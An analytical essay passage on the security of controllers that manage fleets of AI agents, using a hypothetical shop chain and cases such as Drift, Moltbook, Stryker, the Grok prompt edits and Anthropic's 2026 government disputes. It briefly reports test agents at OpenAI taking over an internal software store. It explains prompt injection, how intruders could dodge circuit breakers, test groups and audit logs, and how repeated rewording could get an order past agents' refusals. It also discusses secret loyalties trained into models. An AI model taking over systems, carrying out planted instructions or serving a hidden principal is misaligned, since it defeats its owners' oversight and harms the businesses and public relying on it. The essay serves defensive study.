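Engineers can also divide a controller's fleet into cells, each with its own running copy of the services the agents need. With ten cells of 1,000 shops each, a crash in one cell's copy of the agent store would affect only a tenth of the chain. Engineers can also release changes cell by cell. An administrator could still send a bad change to all ten cells at once, which is one reason to consider separate controllers.

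Cloudflare had introduced both methods for many of its systems by May 2026. The service that runs customers' programs has several cells, and changes go first to one that handles only free customers. The service began more than 50 releases in one week, so staging need not slow a company down, but free customers encounter new faults first. The shop chain could similarly start with shops that have another branch nearby, where an empty shelf does less harm, but it would then lose the random sample on which the 95% depends.

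### Pinned versions and automatic return

Pinning a version protects an agent only from changes to the pinned part. CrowdStrike's customers could hold back software updates but not content files. The example company could pin its own prompt and still receive a worse harness or a changed model from its provider. Pinning also delays good changes, so a company needs someone to review and update old pins.

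Software can shorten a fault by monitoring a measure of health during a release and automatically restoring the previous version if the measure crosses a limit. Cloudflare now does this for most of its configuration changes. Its machines also reject a file they cannot read and keep using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no old file, the service either lets traffic through with reduced functions ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail close"), depending on which would do less harm.

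These measures would have contained the oversized file. They would do less against a bad prompt, because "Choose the supplier with the lowest unit price" is readable. The company would have to monitor results instead, such as the share of orders that arrive late or that shop managers correct. A poorly chosen metric could even keep the fault in place. Software that monitored users' approval of GPT-4o would probably have kept the sycophantic version, since users seemed to like it in the A/B test.

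The company also has to decide which version is good. If staff take three weeks to notice a fault, the previous version may contain it too. Keeping many old versions helps, and changing one thing at a time lets staff tell which change to undo.

### Delayed triggers and urgent fixes

Staging catches a fault only if the fault appears while the test group is still small, so faults with delayed triggers get past it. CrowdStrike's mismatch was harmless for almost five months, until a pattern used the 21st field. Anthropic's bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

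*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes another case, in which the delay lasted only ten minutes. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, which had written a task to remove blocks that customers no longer wanted. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left one value in the request empty, so it received the full list and treated every block on it as due for deletion. Cloudflare completed the release at 17:46 UTC, and the task first ran at 17:56. By the time an engineer stopped it at 18:46, about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks had gone offline.

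The task worked through the list gradually, which kept the damage to a quarter of the blocks. Repair took until 23:03, because some customers had also lost the settings that linked their addresses to Cloudflare's services. Cloudflare had written the task as part of its programme to make changes safer. It now plans to add a circuit breaker, which would halt changes when they happen too fast or affect too much at once.

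A circuit breaker would also help the shops. Suppose that in October the company adds a rule about stocking up for Christmas, and a wording error in it will make every agent order six times the usual amount from 18 December. The rule passes every stage of the release because it has no effect until then. On 18 December the average order rises to $1,500, still below the $2,000 that requires approval, and the fleet's spending rises from about $417,000 an hour to $2.5 million. A breaker that pauses all ordering once the fleet has spent $1 million within an hour would act after about 24 minutes, when some 670 shops had placed bad orders. Running the new prompt in a test system with the date set to 18 December could have prevented those orders too.

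Urgent security fixes create pressure to skip the stages described above, because every hour of testing leaves the rest of the fleet exposed. Suppose fraudsters find a trick that works on 1% of unprotected shop agents each day, and each tricked agent sends them $2,000. If the company releases its fix in stages over two days, 9,700 agents stay exposed on the first day and 7,000 on the second, and the company loses about $334,000.

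Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, while it was protecting customers from a newly disclosed weakness in a popular web framework (Cloudflare, 2025). It was releasing the main change gradually when staff noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They turned the tool off through a system that reached every server within seconds. Turning it off triggered a programming error that had gone undetected for years, and websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had begun building staged release for settings sent through this system after the November outage, but had not finished.

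Alarms went off three minutes after that change, so testing it on a few servers for even ten minutes would probably have revealed the error. When a change is urgent, short stages are often better than none. If the example company restarted 300 agents at once with the fix and watched them for an hour, the delay would cost about $8,000 in extra fraud. The trial would reveal whether the fix stopped agents from ordering, but not whether it made their orders slightly worse.

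### When the controller is silent

Controllers can also fail without sending a faulty change. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that control planes are more likely to break than the systems they manage because they have more parts and dependencies. Control planes can also be more concentrated than they appear. AWS's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* says that many of the company's global services have their control planes in a single region, northern Virginia.

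AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* says that a failed control plane "takes every agent with it". That is true only if the agents need it to keep working. The same guidance recommends that agents finish their current task during a brief outage. Similarly, AWS's *Static stability* says that recovery is most reliable when it requires no changes through the control plane. During Cloudflare's November outage, for example, most customers could not log in to the control panel because the login page depended on a service that had failed, but those already logged in could mostly carry on.

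An agent that loses contact can stop, continue on the last rules it received (its cached rules), or continue with fewer powers. In the table, a shop agent with fewer powers may spend up to $400 on an order instead of $2,000, and may buy only from suppliers it has used in the past month. Larger orders wait for the shop's manager. The last column shows the most the fleet could spend in a day if every order reached the limit, as could happen if the cached rules were faulty.

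| Response | Six-hour outage | Three-day outage | Maximum spending per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | $2.5 million of orders delayed | $30 million of orders delayed | None |
| Continue on cached rules | No orders delayed | No orders delayed, but agents miss changes to suppliers and limits | $80 million |
| Continue with fewer powers | Only large or unusual orders delayed | Same, with a growing backlog for managers | $16 million |

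Stopping is safe for a few hours because the shops keep three days' stock. They run short of milk and bread after a day, and of many other goods after three days. Stopping would be a poor choice for an agent that controlled the shops' refrigerators.

Cached rules suit short outages, but agents using them keep following whatever rules were in force when they lost contact. If head office had just dropped a dishonest supplier, agents that had not yet received the change would continue to buy from it. If version 8 of the prompt was faulty, nobody could replace it until the store recovered. The agents should therefore cache a version that has worked for some time, even if a newer one exists.

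Reducing the purchasing agents' powers seems the best choice in a long outage. The average order is $250, so most orders would still go through, while the worst possible day would cost a fifth as much. An agent might also use the options in sequence, following its cached rules for six hours, then working with fewer powers until the third day, and then stopping. These time limits determine how long an agent can keep using a permission after it has been withdrawn. Head office should not try to stop an agent by cutting contact, because an agent built to work through an outage will carry on.

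The controller can also cause problems when it comes back online. AWS recommends that agents regularly report that they are working, so that the controller can reassign the tasks of any that stop reporting. After an outage, a controller might wrongly classify all 10,000 agents as failed and reassign orders they had already placed. Giving each order a unique number, which suppliers check for duplicates, would prevent double deliveries. The agents should also reconnect at different times to avoid a surge of requests. When Cloudflare restored its service in November, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its control panel for most of another hour.

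While the controller is down, head office also loses its usual way to stop a misbehaving agent. It needs another way to do this, such as asking suppliers to block the agents' accounts, and staff who know how to use it. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so an outage could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to fix it. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised the emergency procedures in April 2026.

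## Takeover of the controller by intruders

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare broke their own systems by accident and started repairs once they noticed. An intruder who takes over a controller chooses what to change and when, and has good reason to make repairs difficult.

### One agent or the whole fleet

A fraudster could use prompt injection, putting text on a supplier's website that tricks one shop's purchasing agent into ordering goods the shop doesn't want. The agent places four orders a day and can spend only $2,000 on each without approval, so the orders would cost the company at most $8,000 a day. They would also look odd next to those of the other 9,999 shops, and head office can cut the agent off from its supplier accounts.

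An intruder with an administrator's login to the controller faces none of these obstacles. The fleet could spend $80 million a day under the present limit, and the intruder may be able to raise it. The intruder's instructions reach the agents as the system prompt, just as the manager's line about unit prices did, so the agents cannot tell that a stranger wrote them. No shop stands out, because they have all changed. If administrators can switch off logging, so can the intruder, and head office may never work out which agents did what.

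Some safeguards against accidents are also weaker against an intruder. A circuit breaker that pauses ordering at $1 million an hour is useless if the intruder can edit the threshold. Staged release relies on a fault affecting the test shops in the same way as the others. An intruder who knows which 300 shops are in the test group can leave them alone, or may be able to skip the test.

An intruder who wants money may do better by stealing small amounts. If the fleet spent $80 million in one day, the company's bank would probably call. Suppose instead that the intruder adds a line to the prompt that makes the agents prefer an accomplice's goods, and the average order rises from $250 to $255. That 2% increase could easily be mistaken for ordinary inflation, yet it costs the company $200,000 a day, or $6 million in 30 days.

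### Read access and write access

Much depends on whether the intruder can only read the agent store or can also write to it.

| Stored item | What reading it gives an intruder | What changing it gives an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Knowledge of how the agents choose suppliers | Command of what all 10,000 agents try to do |
| Permissions | The order size below which nobody checks | A higher limit |
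| Credentials | Direct use of the supplier accounts | The power to lock the company out or swap in other accounts |
| Memory | Past prices, orders and complaints | False notes that remain after staff restore the prompt |
| Log settings | Knowledge of what staff can see | The power to act unseen |

Even read access is dangerous, because it lets an intruder copy the credentials. Anyone with the supplier keys can order goods directly, without going through an agent. The company can stop this by replacing the keys, but if each of its 10,000 shops has accounts with five suppliers, it needs 50,000 new ones.

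Reading the prompt also helps an intruder commit fraud. The intruder can build a copy of the agent and test tricks on it in private. Since all the shops share the prompt, a trick that works on the copy will probably work on most of the shops' agents.

Damage by an intruder with write access is harder to undo than damage by one who can only read, because replacing the keys doesn't fix an altered prompt or false notes in memory. But changes leave evidence that staff can find, such as a prompt version nobody remembers writing, while an intruder who only reads may leave no trace outside the access logs.

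### The tokens held for Drift

In August 2025, intruders used OAuth tokens stolen from Salesloft, the owner of the AI chat agent Drift, to copy data from hundreds of companies. An OAuth token is a string that lets one program use an account on another service. The service issues it after a login, so whoever holds it needs neither the password nor a second login step. Businesses use Drift to deal with their customers, and Salesloft held tokens for the other systems these businesses had connected to Drift, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records.

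Investigators found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from customers' Salesforce accounts to between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

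Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. One of them, Austin Larsen, later told The Record, less cautiously, that there were at least 700 victims. The victims included Cloudflare and two security companies, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, so being skilled at protecting their own systems was not enough to keep them safe.

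The Drift breach is a case of read access because the intruders did their damage with copied tokens. Salesloft's published findings describe stolen tokens and data, but no altered chat agents. Larsen and colleagues observed the intruders then searching the stolen customer records for passwords and keys to AWS and Snowflake, which could have given them access to more systems.

Google also found that the intruders had used tokens for Drift's email connection to get into a few Google Workspace accounts. It then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. The owner of an agent store would need to do the same with its keys after a break-in, because the owner could rarely prove that the intruder had not copied a particular key.

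SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains the spread with the "clean source principle", under which everything a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. Customers' records were only as safe as Salesloft's cloud account, which was only as safe as its GitHub account, although customers thought of Drift as an approved add-on to Salesforce. SpecterOps sells software for mapping such chains, and it fills some gaps with informed guesses. For example, it says the intruders got from GitHub to the cloud using access keys left in the stored code. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft had not explained that step or why the tokens were in that cloud environment. The overall order of events matches the investigators' findings.

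The shop chain should therefore check which other systems have credentials for its agent store. A code repository is an obvious candidate, and an intruder there could also be an AI agent. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI took over a shared internal software store.

The Drift intruders tried to hide their activity by deleting the records of their queries, but Salesforce's logs survived, and customers could use them to see what data the intruders had taken. The tokens presumably gave the intruders only the rights that Drift had. Someone who steals an administrator's login to a controller may well be able to delete the logs too.

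### Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum on which AI agents post, comment and vote. It attracted wide attention in late January 2026, when it reported 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database key within minutes in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser (*Hacking Moltbook*).

Supabase, which supplied the database service, designs keys like the visible one to be public and relies on access rules to limit what their holders can do. Moltbook had not set up these rules, so anyone with the key could read and change the entire database. It contained 1.5 million agent login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations included working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI keys.

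Wiz reported the fault at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook's first fix, at 23:29, stopped outsiders from reading the agents' tokens. But Wiz found that anyone could still change posts, and altered one as a test. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44, over an hour after the first fix, and secured the last exposed tables at 01:00. A company that cleans up after a break-in needs to check read and write access separately.

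About 17,000 people owned the accounts behind the 1.5 million tokens, an average of about 88 accounts each. Moltbook did not check whether an AI agent or a person with a script ran each account, so the number of working agents is unknown and could be far below 1.5 million.

An intruder with the tokens could have impersonated any agent on the site, posting and sending messages under its name even if the agent was switched off. The intruder could not have used the tokens to rewrite an agent's system prompt, tools or permissions. The agent records that Wiz describes contain login tokens, verification codes and popularity scores, while the agents ran elsewhere, many of them on OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents.

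The intruder's influence beyond the site would have depended on what the agents read there. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, warns that potentially millions of agents could have picked up instructions planted in a post and acted on them. "Millions" is too high to use as an estimate, given the doubts about the accounts, and an agent would also have had to read the altered post and mistake its text for an order. What the agent did next would have depended on its tools, as Tran (2026) argues in *Lessons from Moltbook*. An agent with access to its owner's email and files could have leaked them, whereas one that could only use Moltbook could have done little more than post and vote.

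People were already attempting prompt injection through ordinary posts. Tran cites an assessment that flagged 506 attempts in the forum's first 72 hours, most of them from one source. The figure doesn't show how many succeeded. An intruder with write access to the database could have put such text into posts by the most popular agents, where more agents would have seen it.

An intruder on Moltbook could have commanded agents directly only if the agents regularly fetched instructions from a page on the site and obeyed them, which would have made the site a controller. Wiz demonstrated that it could change posts, but it did not report changing a page of standing instructions. Its findings therefore establish that an intruder could control the agents' accounts and change what they read, but not that an intruder could command the agents.

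Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the fault independently of Wiz. Wiz questions the integrity of everything on the site during the exposure. The same mistake would do more harm at the example company. Its agent store contains the prompts themselves, so an intruder would not need an agent to mistake a post for an order.

### Stryker

Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment, lost the use of many staff computers and phones on 11 March 2026 in a cyberattack that involved no AI agents. The company managed the devices with Microsoft Intune, a console from which administrators can configure devices or erase them remotely. Analysts at Cisco Talos think the intruders probably got into the console and used its erase function, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. SOCRadar cites reports that the intruders took over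 an administrator's account and then created a new one with the highest level of rights, but says Stryker has not confirmed the full sequence.

Sources disagree about how many devices the intruders wiped. Cybersecurity Dive says "thousands". According to SOCRadar, BleepingComputer cited a source familiar with the investigation who put the number at nearly 80,000 between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC. Handala, the Iran-linked group that took responsibility, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems, according to TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices*. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) give no number.

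The middle figure of 80,000 devices seems the most credible. Stryker has about 56,000 employees, so that would be about 1.4 devices per employee. Handala's claim would require more than 3.5 per employee, and the group had an obvious motive to exaggerate. If the middle figure is right, the console wiped about 440 devices a minute.

The attackers' three hours of commands disrupted Stryker's manufacturing, ordering and shipping, and hospitals had to reschedule some operations that needed personalised implants. According to MassDevice, Stryker said on 9 April, four weeks after the attack, that its manufacturing network was fully operational again and that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results.

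Stryker at first said it had found no malware. On 23 March it announced that investigators had identified a malicious file, which the intruders had used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread between computers. This fits the account of a wipe through Intune, since the intruders did not need a program that could spread if the console already reached every device.

The case is relevant to agents because managed devices and agents both carry out commands from whoever controls the console. A device erases itself when Intune sends the command, and an agent runs on whatever prompt the store supplies. Either way, the intruder uses a function that the owner needs and cannot simply remove.

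The damage intruders can do depends more on which devices and agents the controller can reach than on who owns them. According to Tom's Hardware, Stryker employees reported that the intruders also wiped personal devices enrolled for work. Systems that the console could not reach kept working. Stryker found no damage to its connected hospital beds or its services on Amazon's and Google's clouds, which ran separately from the affected Microsoft environment.

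Agents are easier to repair than the comparison with wiped devices suggests. A wipe destroys the data on each device, so somebody has to set each one up again. An agent is mostly a stored record, so engineers can repair the agents for 10,000 shops within six hours by restoring one clean copy of the shared prompt, if the intruder has not destroyed that copy too.

Tampering with an agent can be harder to detect than wiping a laptop. A wiped laptop obviously stops working and can do no further harm, but a purchasing agent that an intruder has rewritten could overpay by $5 an order for months before anyone noticed.

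The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) responded by urging organisations to strengthen administrators' logins, limit each administrator to the actions and devices the job requires, and require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices. If each administrator at the example company could make changes at only 1,000 shops, one stolen login would affect a tenth of the chain. That limit would fail if the thief could use the login to create an unrestricted administrator account, as the intruders reportedly did at Stryker.

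### Defences that assume an honest controller

Some published defences protect a company from its agents but assume that the controller can be trusted. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), for example, proposes a system in which agents hold no credentials for the resources they need to change. An agent proposes an action to the controller, which may issue a signed, single-use permission for exactly that action. A separate gateway holds the credentials and carries out the agent's request only if it matches the permission.

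In the shop chain, an agent with permission to order 40 cases of water could not order 400, or order 40 twice, even if a fraudster fully controlled it. To test the rule against using a permission twice, He and Yu ran 6,560 competing attempts to claim 82 permissions, and exactly 82 succeeded.

These guarantees hold only while the controller has not been compromised, as He and Yu acknowledge. They assume that an attacker cannot modify the parts that set policy, issue permissions and hold credentials, or steal the keys those parts use. They distinguish the takeover of a model from the takeover of a control plane, and state that a compromised issuer "can still authorize harmful effects". An intruder who controls the issuer can have it sign a permission for 400 cases, and the gateway will accept the permission because the signature is genuine. An employee who misuses a genuine login could do the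 same.

The assumption is reasonable for the problem He and Yu set themselves, because every security design has to trust something. Their design also gives some protection against theft, since an intruder who takes over an agent finds no supplier keys there. But the keys are now in the gateway, which makes it a more attractive target, and the result of the 6,560 attempts doesn't show how hard the gateway would be to break into.

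Tallam (2026) makes a similar assumption in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. In this design, a single component, the "reasoning plane", rules on every action an agent proposes, and the company's existing security systems enforce its rulings. Tallam places the component inside the trust boundary and acknowledges that compromising it "would be catastrophic".

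Tallam proposes making a compromise detectable. The component always reaches the same decision from the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun recorded decisions and look for any that come out differently. This should catch an intruder who overrides the company's policy. It probably wouldn't catch one who rewrites the policy unless the auditor had a trustworthy copy of the original, because the recorded decisions would agree with the rewritten version.

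The auditor also needs a complete log. Tallam tested a log in which each record is mathematically linked to the one before it, so that a missing record breaks the chain. In 2,000 trials, each deleting one random record, the chain revealed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed deletions at the end of the log because no later record refers to the last one. Adding regular signed statements identifying the latest record raised detection to 100%.

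An intruder, though, would delete the newest records rather than random ones, because those describe the break-in. They are at the end of the log, where the plain chain is weakest. The signed statements correct this weakness only if the intruder cannot sign them too, so Tallam wants the log's integrity to depend on something outside the component that makes the decisions.

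## Misuse and coercion of those who run the controller

The Drift and Stryker intruders needed stolen tokens or someone else's login, but the people who run a controller already have valid logins. A system that checks only the sender's identity will therefore accept whatever they send. Whether they can make a harmful change then depends on whether someone else can refuse it.

At the shop chain, the careless insider could be the manager who, without asking anyone, told the agents to choose the lowest unit price. The manager meant well and will help undo the damage. A malicious insider might be an engineer who takes a bribe from a drinks company to add a line that makes the agents prefer its products. The edit looks routine in the logs because making such edits is the engineer's job. The engineer must still hide the line from colleagues, because any of them could report it.

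The chief executive has less need to hide. An engineer who refuses to add the line may lose the job to one who will, and the edit breaks no company rule if the chief executive makes the rules. A state can also order the chief executive to hand over the company's purchase records, stop buying from certain suppliers or shut the agents down. Some of these orders are good for the public. If a brand of baby food is contaminated, a controller that can within six hours stop 10,000 shops from ordering it is very useful.

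Requiring a second person's approval works best against the two insiders. It is less effective against a leader, who may be able to appoint both approvers, or a state, which can give its order to everyone in the company at once.

### Two edits to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, which answers users of the social network X. Two edits to Grok's system prompt in 2025 changed its answers to the public, and xAI attributed both to people acting without approval.

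In February, users noticed a line in Grok's prompt, which they could read at the time, instructing it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was "working as it should". That description is generous, because one employee was able to change Grok's answers and people outside the company found the problem.

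In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. The news channel CNBC got similar replies when it questioned Grok.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, dates the edit to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Somebody had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. Publishing prompts has limits of its own, but in February it was how users found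 the offending line.

Outsiders could confirm the strange replies in May and the wording of the February line. Almost everything else comes from xAI, including the claims that nobody had approved the edits, that the employee behind the February edit meant well, and that somebody bypassed a working review process in May. xAI did not name the person who made the May edit or explain how it got past the review. When users asked Grok, one reply attributed the edit to a rogue employee, while an earlier reply contained a denial of any special programming. Neither reply is evidence, because a model has no record of who edited its prompt.

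The May edit could therefore have been careless or malicious. Some people suspected Musk, who had made similar claims about South Africa, but these reports contain no evidence that he ordered it. Only xAI has the records that could settle the matter, and it would have a conflict of interest in investigating its own leader. A similar edit at the shop chain would also be harder for outsiders to notice, because millions of people can see Grok's public replies but hardly anyone outside the chain sees its purchase orders.

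### Why a leader needs other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine the leader's case at its most extreme in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their central argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes or keeps power over a country needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, civil servants and workers.
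2. Those people can refuse, and the prospect of refusal restrains leaders.
3. Sufficiently capable AI agents could do these people's work while obeying one person or a small group.
4. Central control of such agents would therefore remove the restraint.

History supports the claim about cooperation, but a coup doesn't need the whole army. Some have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the other forces stayed out of the way. Soldiers' refusal is also an unreliable check, since more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. It has worked much better in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their fellow soldiers to be as well.

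A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. If each of n people in a plot has an independent probability q of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that any one person exposes the plot, is 1%, a plot of ten people stays secret 90% of the time, but a plot of 500 stays secret only 0.7% of the time. These figures assume that people decide independently, which real people don't do. Plotters know this and try to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded, so that everyone gives up resisting together.

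Agents with the same model and prompt tend to accept or refuse an order together, so 10,000 of them don't provide 10,000 separate chances of refusal. Nobody else learns of a refusal unless the software reports it, so a leader can keep rewording the order in private. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting past the agents' training, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of success. By contrast, a general who asked 300 officers one by one to join a coup would probably be arrested long before reaching the last one.

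The same reasoning applies to ordinary fraud. Suppose the chain's chief executive wants to cheat suppliers by claiming that one delivery in 20 arrived spoiled. Thousands of human buyers would have to lie, and some would reveal the fraud. But if the chain uses purchasing agents that can file complaints, one line in their shared prompt could bring in $500,000 a day in false refunds, and only the few people who can read the prompt would know. The agents might refuse, but the company would then be relying on the model's training, rather than its employees' consciences, to prevent the fraud.

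Forethought expects pressure for agents to follow the law, especially in armies and governments, and doesn't expect them to be blindly obedient by default. But it gives several reasons why that pressure might fail. A head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army and can cite that claim to demand obedient machines. It is also hard to specify what an agent should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. In a war or other emergency, a government might deploy such machines before anyone has settled which takes priority.

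### Secret loyalties

In these scenarios, everybody can know whom the agents obey, but an agent can also have a secret loyalty. It then appears to serve its owner or the public while being disposed to serve one person or group, called the principal. The model learns this disposition in training, so restoring a clean prompt doesn't remove it, as it would remove a hidden line in the prompt.

For example, the provider of the shops' model might train it to favour one drinks company, but only on orders too small for a human to check. Every record in the chain's agent store would look normal. Every other customer that used the model would get the same bias.

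Forethought worries most about the chief executive of an AI company. At present, making a prominent model secretly loyal to the chief executive would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems took over that work and answered to the chief executive, that person could tell them to make the next model secretly loyal, and that model could do the same to its successor. By the time an army bought a later model, the tampering might be several generations old, and tests at purchase might come too late.

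Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover. Detection methods should improve too. Auditors could still fall behind if the company had much better AI than they did, or denied them access to the model's internals and training data.

### Objections to the argument

Forethought recommends training agents to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone add secret loyalties or get around security. This safeguard can fail because the person it is meant to restrain may control the training. AI companies also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have few safeguards, and a chief executive could demand access to one. Trained refusals are much more useful if an outsider learns of them, so Forethought wants independent reviewers to check the logs and agents to alert those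 reviewers when somebody asks for help with a coup.

Rival AI systems could also keep a would-be dictator in check. If several companies have comparable models, their systems can inspect one another, and no one group has a monopoly on the best hacking or planning. Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher with a single leading developer, and it urges governments to buy military AI from several developers. However, rising costs could reduce the number of leading companies, and once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large advantage. Rivals offer less protection against misuse inside one organisation, because they normally can't see its agents' instructions.

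Coups and fraud are already illegal, but courts depend on police officers, officials and sometimes soldiers to carry out their orders, and in this scenario AI agents could replace those people. The law keeps most of its force as long as humans hold those jobs. It also has gaps. Forethought notes that adding a secret loyalty to a model may not itself be a crime.

The doubts about feasibility are harder to answer. The argument requires AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning and hacking, and the scenarios without human soldiers also require capable robots. Forethought said in April 2025 that such abilities were far beyond existing systems, but that many researchers thought them plausible within five to ten years. It added that military competition would encourage rushed deployment and that automating part of an army could be enough. The doubt about abilities has since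 weakened, at least for hacking. By June 2026, the US government was so worried about what two commercial models could do that it restricted them. It is still doubtful whether an army would give a large armed force to machines that one person could command. That seems the weakest step in the argument that AI could enable coups, but the fraud at the shop chain doesn't depend on it.

A leader could also remove the safeguards first. Forethought concedes this but thinks many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so obstacles would still deter them. Some safeguards are also outside one leader's control, such as a supplier's terms of service, which a government can't rewrite on its own. Two disputes in 2026 tested how much protection a supplier can give when the government is pressuring it.

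### A government order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that by the next day both models were off and a US official had confirmed the letter.

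The US government was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify weaknesses in software, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote for Reuters. The letter cited a section of the export regulations and a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

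Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, that the weaknesses it had seen were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all releases of advanced models, a view in which it had an obvious commercial interest. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

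The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it, so outsiders could not easily judge the evidence. In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls, and both models returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to his department's new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

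Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. In a letter to the company, described by Thomas and colleagues, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government therefore kept some influence over the company after the order ended. It had publicly demanded a shutdown and later cooperation, but none of these accounts describes an order to change how the models behaved, which customers would have found harder to notice than a shutdown.

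If the shop agents had run on Fable 5, they would have stopped because of a dispute that didn't involve the shop chain. Over 19 days, they would have failed to place $190 million of orders. The chain could have used its controller to switch the agents to another model, but it would have needed to test the change. If it had already chosen a replacement, a two-day staged release would have finished before most of the shops' stock ran out, though the fresh food would have run out by then.

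### Whether a supplier's influence is a security risk

The other dispute began with Anthropic's contract with the US Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense. The department used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written with surveillance by AI in mind.

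On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) later noted that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The government formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

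| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk under the law | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To retaliate against Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
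| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands |

Both cases raised the question of what Anthropic could do to a model that the department was already using. The government at first relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to the deployed model, then backed away from it. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. It also found that the company couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy there. Anthropic can, however, cut off its ordinary customers' access to a model, and in June it switched off two models for all of them.

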